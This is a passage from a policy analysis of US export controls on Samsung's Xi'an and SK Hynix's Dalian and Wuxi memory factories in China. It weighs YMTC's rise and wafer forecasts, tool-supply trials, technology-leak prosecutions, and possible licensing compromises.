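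The consultation ended on 15 November. China proposed controls on battery cathode technology in January 2025 and put them into force that July. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes that process. At a similar pace, the memory rule would become final in the spring of 2027.

None of this should hold up the current conversion in Xi'an, because V9 doesn't use wafer bonding and Samsung is bringing the technology into China. The rule matters more for V10 in Korea. It could also complicate SK Hynix's idea of developing flash with more than 300 layers in Dalian and later making it in America. If Chinese officials treated the design as Chinese technology, SK Hynix would need China's permission to export it, as well as America's permission to bring in the equipment.

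### New fabs and Chinese tools

YMTC's third fab in Wuhan was due to start operating in 2026. Omdia expects it to make 90,000 wafers that year and 575,000 in 2027, according to *China's YMTC projected to overtake SK hynix in NAND wafer input* (Jie, 2026). YMTC plans to start building a fourth fab in 2027, mainly to supply data centres with flash of more than 300 layers. Even if construction goes quickly, the fourth fab is unlikely to produce large volumes before 2029.

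Chinese companies supply just over half the equipment in YMTC's third fab. For its fourth, YMTC wants at least 60% and perhaps 70%, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), but it hasn't placed formal orders. *YMTC ubrzava zamenu strane tehnologije* (2026) reports that the toolmakers Naura and AMEC stand to gain most, in cleaning, polishing and etching. YMTC is also drawing suppliers to Wuhan, where 17 companies have signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan ($900 million), according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026).

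A fab with 70% Chinese equipment can still depend completely on foreign companies, because it can't run without the other 30%. Advanced flash still requires foreign tools, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). If those tools include the etchers for the deepest holes or the instruments that find faults inside them, adding more Chinese cleaning equipment won't end that dependence.

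US restrictions have hurt YMTC more directly than its Korean rivals. YMTC is on the Entity List, a US list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, while Samsung and SK Hynix could import equipment freely for their Chinese factories until the end of 2025. YMTC still gained market share. 凤凰网 attributes this to uncertainty about the rules, which left the Korean companies unsure how much to invest in China. This explanation is plausible for Xi'an, where Samsung fell more than a year behind its V9 schedule. But the flash glut of 2023 also held back investment, and Samsung has since prioritised DRAM for commercial reasons.

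The restrictions probably also strengthened YMTC's position in China by giving the country's government and toolmakers a reason to support it. But they made its production more expensive and kept foreign customers away.

Money is unlikely to be YMTC's main limit. The company completed its pre-listing review in August, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026), and flash prices have been very high. YMTC may spend some of its money on DRAM. Borecraft's claim in May that it was building DRAM capacity has little evidence behind it, but doing so would make commercial sense because DRAM is scarcer than flash. Any clean-room space YMTC used for DRAM would leave less for flash, which would ease the pressure on Xi'an and Dalian but add to it on Wuxi.

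### Will YMTC pass SK Hynix?

Omdia forecasts that YMTC will start 666,000 flash wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, up from 345,000 in the first quarter of 2026. It expects SK Hynix, including Solidigm, to stay at 450,000, which would put YMTC 48% ahead.

YMTC may pass SK Hynix much earlier than that. In August, Omdia forecast 2.5 million wafers for YMTC in 2027, an average of 625,000 a quarter, which would put it ahead by early in the year. A Korean research institute, cited by 권, puts YMTC's present capacity at about 200,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a quarter. But YMTC may start fewer wafers than it has capacity for, and the figure might include the separate wafers for control circuits.

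Omdia's count of 345,000 wafers very likely leaves out those that carry only control circuits. If they had made up half the count, YMTC would have needed to get two-thirds more storage from each memory wafer than SK Hynix did to ship what it shipped in the second quarter. That is hard to believe of a company that mainly makes 160- and 232-layer flash.

Counting memory wafers only, YMTC seems to have got about 17% less storage from each wafer than SK Hynix. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that wafers started in one quarter were shipped as chips in the next. If the gap stayed the same, 48% more wafers than SK Hynix would give YMTC about 23% more storage. SK Hynix should widen the gap, because it plans to have more than half of its Korean flash capacity making 321-layer chips by the end of 2026. But YMTC would still ship more storage unless its storage per wafer fell below about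 two-thirds of SK Hynix's.

SK Hynix can't build its way out of this quickly. Its next Korean flash fab, M17 in Cheongju, will cost 19.1 trillion won and should start production in the first half of 2029. Samsung is safer, with a forecast of 4.85 million wafers in 2027. (That is about 400,000 a month, a third more than BusinessKorea's estimates imply, so wafer counts from different firms don't mix well.)

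The weakest part of the forecast is demand. YMTC would be adding wafers in a year of falling prices, and its strongest products are in the consumer market, where flash is already in surplus. It might run below capacity or accept lower profits to gain customers.

### Why buyers choose YMTC

*YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that in late 2025 TechInsights put YMTC's prices 10–20% below those of its Korean, American and Japanese rivals. TechInsights also pointed to government support for local components and growing use by Chinese phone and laptop brands. The 2026 shortage gave buyers another reason to choose YMTC, which had flash to sell.

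Samsung itself created some of the opening for YMTC. Its share of world flash shipments fell from 32% to 25% in two years because it gave priority to DRAM, according to Asiae's *Samsung Electronics Tops NAND Market in Q2*. Still, YMTC had already passed 10% of world shipments in early 2025, when flash was cheap and easy to get, so price and policy must have helped it before supply shortages did.

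The upgrades help most with supply. To regain the 2.5 percentage points of market share it lost in China, Samsung would have to increase its sales there by about 7%, all taken from rivals. Xi'an's extra output should easily cover that, but Samsung earns more selling V9 chips to data centres around the world than to Chinese phone makers. SK Hynix would need about 18% more sales, and converting the Dalian factory may add hardly any storage output without more etching machines.

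Better flash also lowers the cost per bit, so Samsung could match YMTC's discount. But a price war would be less attractive to Samsung, which answers to private shareholders, than to YMTC, which has state support. Upgrades also don't change the preference for Chinese components, which is likely to be strongest among state-owned buyers.

Samsung and SK Hynix have a better chance of holding the Chinese data centre market than of winning back consumer devices. Their drives are well established in data centres, and a cloud company has more to lose from an unreliable drive than a phone maker has from a slightly slower chip. SK Hynix has also committed at least half of its flash capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term contracts. Competition will become harder when YMTC can supply Chinese cloud companies with enterprise drives in large numbers, which it could start doing with its 294-layer flash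 before the fourth fab opens.

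## Should Washington let the factories be upgraded?

The case for letting Samsung and SK Hynix convert their existing flash lines is fairly strong, mainly because YMTC already makes some chips with as many layers as Samsung's V9. The case for letting SK Hynix add wafers or develop new generations of flash in Dalian is weaker, though much of the public argument treats the two as a single question.

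### Who wants what

The most prominent opponent of upgrades is Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. When the department revoked the Korean companies' standing permission in 2025, Kessler argued that the permission had put US companies "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Kessler's superior, Howard Lutnick, reportedly seemed keen on a deal that would bring a flash memory factory to the United States. A disagreement between them would probably go to the White House.

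Members of Congress mostly want tighter controls, but many are focused on Chinese companies. In July 2026, a group of lawmakers asked Lutnick to ban imports of memory chips from China (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). The chair of the House committee on competition with China wanted to stop American companies from buying from CXMT and YMTC, according to TechNews's *美國會議員籲川普政府，禁止美企採購中國記憶體晶片* (2026). A ban on all memory chips from China would also cover those Samsung makes in Xi'an, though the lawmakers were complaining about Chinese manufacturers.

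Micron pressed the Trump administration to stop Apple from buying CXMT and YMTC chips, and argued that it could ease the shortage by building American plants faster, according to The News International's *Micron presses Trump to block Apple's China chip plan* (2026). Micron would gain from limits on the Xi'an and Dalian factories because it competes with Samsung and SK Hynix, but this campaign isn't evidence that it has asked for those limits.

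South Korea's government has defended the factories in more general terms. After the 2025 revocation, its industry ministry said it had stressed to Washington that the factories' smooth operation mattered to the global supply chain. This argument supports keeping them running, but only indirectly supports upgrading them. An industry official told Nam that a single company would struggle to resolve SK Hynix's dilemma, so the companies may need their government to ask for upgrades directly.

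American toolmakers, which have an obvious interest in selling to the Korean factories, have long argued that they lose sales to foreign competitors when those competitors don't face the same restrictions. Among outside analysts, Lee (2026) argues in an opinion article, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, that Washington risks burdening the companies whose investment it needs. Oxford Analytica warns in *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* that unwinding Korean chip production in China could disrupt global markets. It also lists industrial espionage and tighter Chinese security laws among the reasons Korean companies have become less enthusiastic about China.

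### The case for permission

Samsung says its upgrade serves customers around the world, including American ones, but it is hard to establish where Xi'an's chips end up. Chinese customers may buy up to half of Samsung's flash, and Xi'an makes only about a third, so the factory's whole output could in principle stay in China.

This matters less than it seems, because Samsung can fill many orders from its factories in either China or Korea. If Xi'an produced less, Chinese buyers would compete with everyone else for flash memory from Korea. Xi'an and Dalian together produce roughly a sixth of the world's flash, based on the companies' shares of world shipments and TrendForce's estimates of how much they make in China.

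SK Hynix's Wuxi plant may be more of a local supplier. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that TrendForce expected SK Hynix to use the plant to meet Chinese demand and make older consumer DRAM. At the time, SK Hynix had reportedly given up on moving Wuxi from 1y to 1z. It has since moved the plant to 1a, a generation beyond 1z, so that forecast is a poor guide to the plant today.

The factories make a sixth of the world's flash, but they would keep running without upgrades, and the world would lose only the extra storage from newer chips. TrendForce expects a flash surplus in 2027, so that loss would do little harm for a while. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has warned that memory shortages could worsen in 2027 and 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*), but DRAM is much scarcer than flash. World supply is therefore a good reason to keep the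 factories open but only a modest reason to upgrade them quickly.

Supporters also argue that refusing the upgrades would hand the Chinese market to YMTC and CXMT. Yang and Jin warned in *Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix drop* (2025) that losing the exemption could make the Korean companies less competitive. But US rules were only one reason for YMTC's gains, and those rules don't stop Samsung from selling ordinary flash made in Korea to Chinese phone makers.

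Samsung is giving flash factory space in Korea to DRAM, and SK Hynix's next Korean flash factory isn't due to start production until the first half of 2029. Refusing upgrades would therefore probably help YMTC for the next few years. It would do little for CXMT, because SK Hynix has already finished upgrading its Wuxi factory.

How Washington treats the Chinese companies themselves may matter more. For this reason, some analysts cited by 고 expect the Korean companies to gain overall from the MATCH Act, the pending bill on chipmaking equipment.

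Lost tool sales are a weaker argument for allowing the upgrades than they first appear. Applied Materials sold $8.53 billion of equipment and services in China in its 2025 financial year, 30% of its total sales, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Most of that can't have come from the Korean companies. Their reported investment in Xi'an, Dalian and Wuxi came to about $1 billion in 2025, and not all of it went to American suppliers. Deutsche Bank expects China's market for wafer equipment to reach $28 billion in 2026. Even if the Korean companies spent three times the reported amount, they would account for about a tenth of a market that size.

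The argument about investment in the United States has better evidence, at least for SK Hynix. Solidigm planned to build factories in New York only if it got licences for Dalian, and it dropped the plan when the licences didn't come. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Ma quotes the trade researcher Li Yong, who argues that companies can't afford to invest in America if Washington damages their business in China. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but the New York governor's office also blamed Washington for the loss of the project.

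The effect is limited, though. The flash market had weakened, and extra sales from Dalian would have covered only part of the cost. SK Hynix is still building its $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, which should start mass production in the second half of 2029. No one has reported a similar link between Samsung's licences and its American investments.

US policies also conflict with each other. On 4 December, the day Reuters reported the end of the New York plan, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that don't set up production in the United States, Ma reports, citing The Korea Herald. American trade officials have objected to excess capacity in Korea's memory industry, although their proposed tariffs exclude semiconductors. SK Hynix therefore can't count on Washington's approval if it moves production from China to Korea.

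### The AMEC trials

Losing this year's orders is a smaller threat to American toolmakers than the Korean companies learning to manage without American tools. On 5 August 2026, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for possible use in their Chinese factories. Two of Reuters' three sources said the evaluations had begun about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them import American tools.

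Samsung told Reuters that it hadn't tested AMEC equipment for use in its China factory and hadn't considered doing so. SK Hynix declined to comment. Samsung's denial contradicts the sources, so the report is more reliable about SK Hynix than about Samsung.

The trials hadn't led to a decision on wider use. According to the sources, the companies are keeping Chinese suppliers as a backup for maintaining and upgrading existing lines, not for adding capacity. YMTC already uses AMEC equipment, which gives the companies some reason to think the machines will work. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese tools can cost 20–30% less than comparable foreign ones.

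A month before the Reuters report, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) described what looks like the opposite policy. Both companies were replacing some Chinese-made tools with equipment from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, in case US controls tightened. The two reports are compatible if the companies are preparing for two different rules. Chinese tools would help their factories in China keep running under a ban on American equipment, while avoiding Chinese tools elsewhere would protect the companies if Washington restricted Chinese equipment. Reuters also said it was unclear whether the companies would install Chinese tools in Korea, because of concerns about security and intellectual property.

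China Economic Review's *TAKEAWAY* (2026) argues that US controls may help Chinese toolmakers, since an order from Samsung or SK Hynix would improve AMEC's reputation and encourage others to buy. That is plausible, but Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly without Korean customers. Deutsche Bank estimates that AMEC and three others could take 25–30% of the Chinese market in 2026, or $7–8.4 billion.

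If the trials began in mid-2024, the companies still had open-ended permission to import American equipment, and fear of losing access was enough to make them look for alternatives. Approving V9 for one more year would therefore do little to stop them from looking, but a dependable supply of parts and servicing might.

### The case against permission

Advanced production in China trains people who can later work for Chinese companies. Samsung is sending engineers from Korea to get the V9 lines running, and local staff will learn from them. Suppliers also learn as they adapt their products to a demanding customer.

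Chinese state media present this as an advantage. Global Times quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a research institute in Beijing, praising China's dense network of chip factories, packaging plants and suppliers. An American opponent of the upgrades could use the quotation to argue that every new line in Xi'an strengthens that network.

It is unclear how much YMTC could learn from V9. YMTC already makes a 294-layer chip in small quantities, and it joins memory and control wafers in a way that Samsung plans to adopt only with V10. Samsung is more likely to be ahead in details such as molybdenum wiring, and in getting high yields from thousands of wafers. Those skills are valuable, but they wouldn't enable China to make a new kind of flash.

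SK Hynix may also research chips with more than 300 layers in Dalian, which carries a greater risk. Engineers learn much more from developing a process than from running a finished one, because they find out why each step works and which alternatives failed. Not everything would transfer to YMTC, whose design differs from Intel's floating-gate design, but knowing how to etch deep holes and control warped wafers would be useful to any flash maker.

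Opponents also worry that the factories make it easier for Beijing to pressure the Korean companies. China's government can influence permits, customers and competition rulings, and a company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country has a lot to lose. Lee notes that Global Times has already urged Korean chipmakers to resist US pressure.

China can put pressure on a chipmaker that has no wafer factory there, as it did when it restricted Micron's sales in 2023. But more production in China would make the Korean companies more vulnerable. Dalian already makes 40–45% of SK Hynix's flash. If filling the empty space there raised its output by half, and production in Korea stayed the same, that share would rise to 50–55%. Samsung's conversion is less worrying in this respect, because it makes each wafer more valuable but probably reduces the number made at the site.

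The argument about fairness to American companies is weaker. The Commerce Department complained that no US-owned fab in China had the Korean companies' old privilege, but no American company makes advanced memory wafers there. Intel sold its Dalian fab to SK Hynix, and Micron's Xi'an plant packages and tests chips.

Micron could still suffer if upgraded Korean-owned factories pushed flash prices down. But it makes most of its flash in Singapore, and its new American fabs are for DRAM. Blocking V9 in Xi'an would therefore protect Micron's profits more than American factory jobs. The argument would be stronger against a further upgrade at Wuxi, which makes DRAM, but SK Hynix hasn't announced one.

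### Where leaked technology came from

Korean courts and prosecutors have dealt with several cases of memory technology reaching China. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing the company's 18-nanometre DRAM technology to CXMT. In December 2025, prosecutors indicted ten people over the alleged transfer of a 10-nanometre-class Samsung DRAM process to CXMT. They said a departing researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Both cases centred on technology and staff from Samsung's operations in Korea.

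In another case, prosecutors indicted a former SK Hynix employee in May 2025 over a leak in China. They alleged that the employee, who had worked at the company's Chinese subsidiary, photographed thousands of pages of confidential material, including some on image sensors and chip bonding, before moving to a chip company owned by Huawei.

In a 2023 indictment, prosecutors accused a former executive of both Samsung and SK Hynix of using stolen Samsung designs to plan a copy of one of Samsung's chip factories. The copy was to be built about 1.5 kilometres from Samsung's Xi'an plant, but the project lost its main investor and never went ahead. The planned location doesn't mean the designs came from the Xi'an plant.

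These cases suggest that keeping a process in Korea doesn't keep it secret. CXMT allegedly got what it needed by recruiting people, which it can do wherever they work. But the record may understate leaks from the factories in China, because Korean investigators can search offices and question suspects much more easily in Korea than in Xi'an or Dalian. They may never learn of a Chinese employee who joins a local competitor.

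The two CXMT cases also involve DRAM, where the Korean companies are well ahead. A leak from Wuxi could do more damage than one from Xi'an, but SK Hynix does the EUV steps in Korea, which keeps part of the recipe out of China.

### Between refusal and free permission

Washington's published policy lets the Korean companies maintain the factories but not upgrade them. This avoids a sudden closure and gives the companies time to move production. But the plants will gradually become uncompetitive, because older flash costs more per bit and toolmakers eventually stop supplying parts for old machines. YMTC would then win customers without having to improve its products, and American toolmakers would lose the factories' business anyway.

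Congress could remove even this option. The MATCH Act would bar ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If the final law treated Korean-owned factories the same way, ASML's engineers couldn't maintain the machines there. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the bill may slip to 2027.

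A cap on layers would allow some progress and be easy to check by examining a finished chip. SK Hynix reportedly has such a cap already, at 240 layers. The same limit would stop Samsung from making V9 at Xi'an while YMTC moves to 294 layers. A limit of about 290 would allow V9 but not Samsung's V10 or SK Hynix's 321-layer flash. But layer counts are a crude measure of progress, and a cap doesn't limit how many wafers a factory makes.

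Washington could instead restrict particular machines, as it did with EUV. Taipei Times (2021) reported that US officials objected to SK Hynix's plan to install EUV machines at Wuxi. Wuxi still reached 1a by sending wafers to Korea, though advancing much further that way would be expensive. For flash, the equivalent might be the cryogenic etchers that Samsung expects to need for V10. This approach wouldn't stop a company from filling Mod B with older machines, and it would work poorly if Japan or China could supply the restricted machines.

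Tying licences to investment in the United States would give Washington something in return, but it would also make a security restriction negotiable. A factory in New York wouldn't remove any danger from more production in Dalian, and if there is no danger, the restriction has little justification. Other companies would ask for the same deal. Timing is also a problem, because SK Hynix wanted the machines in Dalian first, to help pay for an American factory that would take years to build. Washington could release licences in stages as construction advanced, but SK Hynix would then get less of the money from Dalian when it needed it most.

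Licences lasting several years would help Samsung and SK Hynix plan and give them less reason to buy Chinese tools. The Commerce Department would lose its yearly chance to change the terms, but it could limit that loss by offering longer licences only for parts, servicing and like-for-like replacements. Even then, the companies couldn't rely on the licences completely, since their previous permission had no expiry date and Washington revoked it with 120 days' notice.

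The most sensible compromise is probably to combine long-term upkeep licences with a cap of about 290 layers and a limit on each site's wafers. Samsung could finish its V9 conversion, and SK Hynix could convert its existing lines in Dalian. Mod B would stay partly empty, and research on chips with more than 300 layers would stay out of China. SK Hynix would lose the most, because converting Dalian without many more etchers may add little storage. Washington would have to give up its stated opposition to better technology in the factories, and probably any hope of using Dalian to bring a flash factory to New York.
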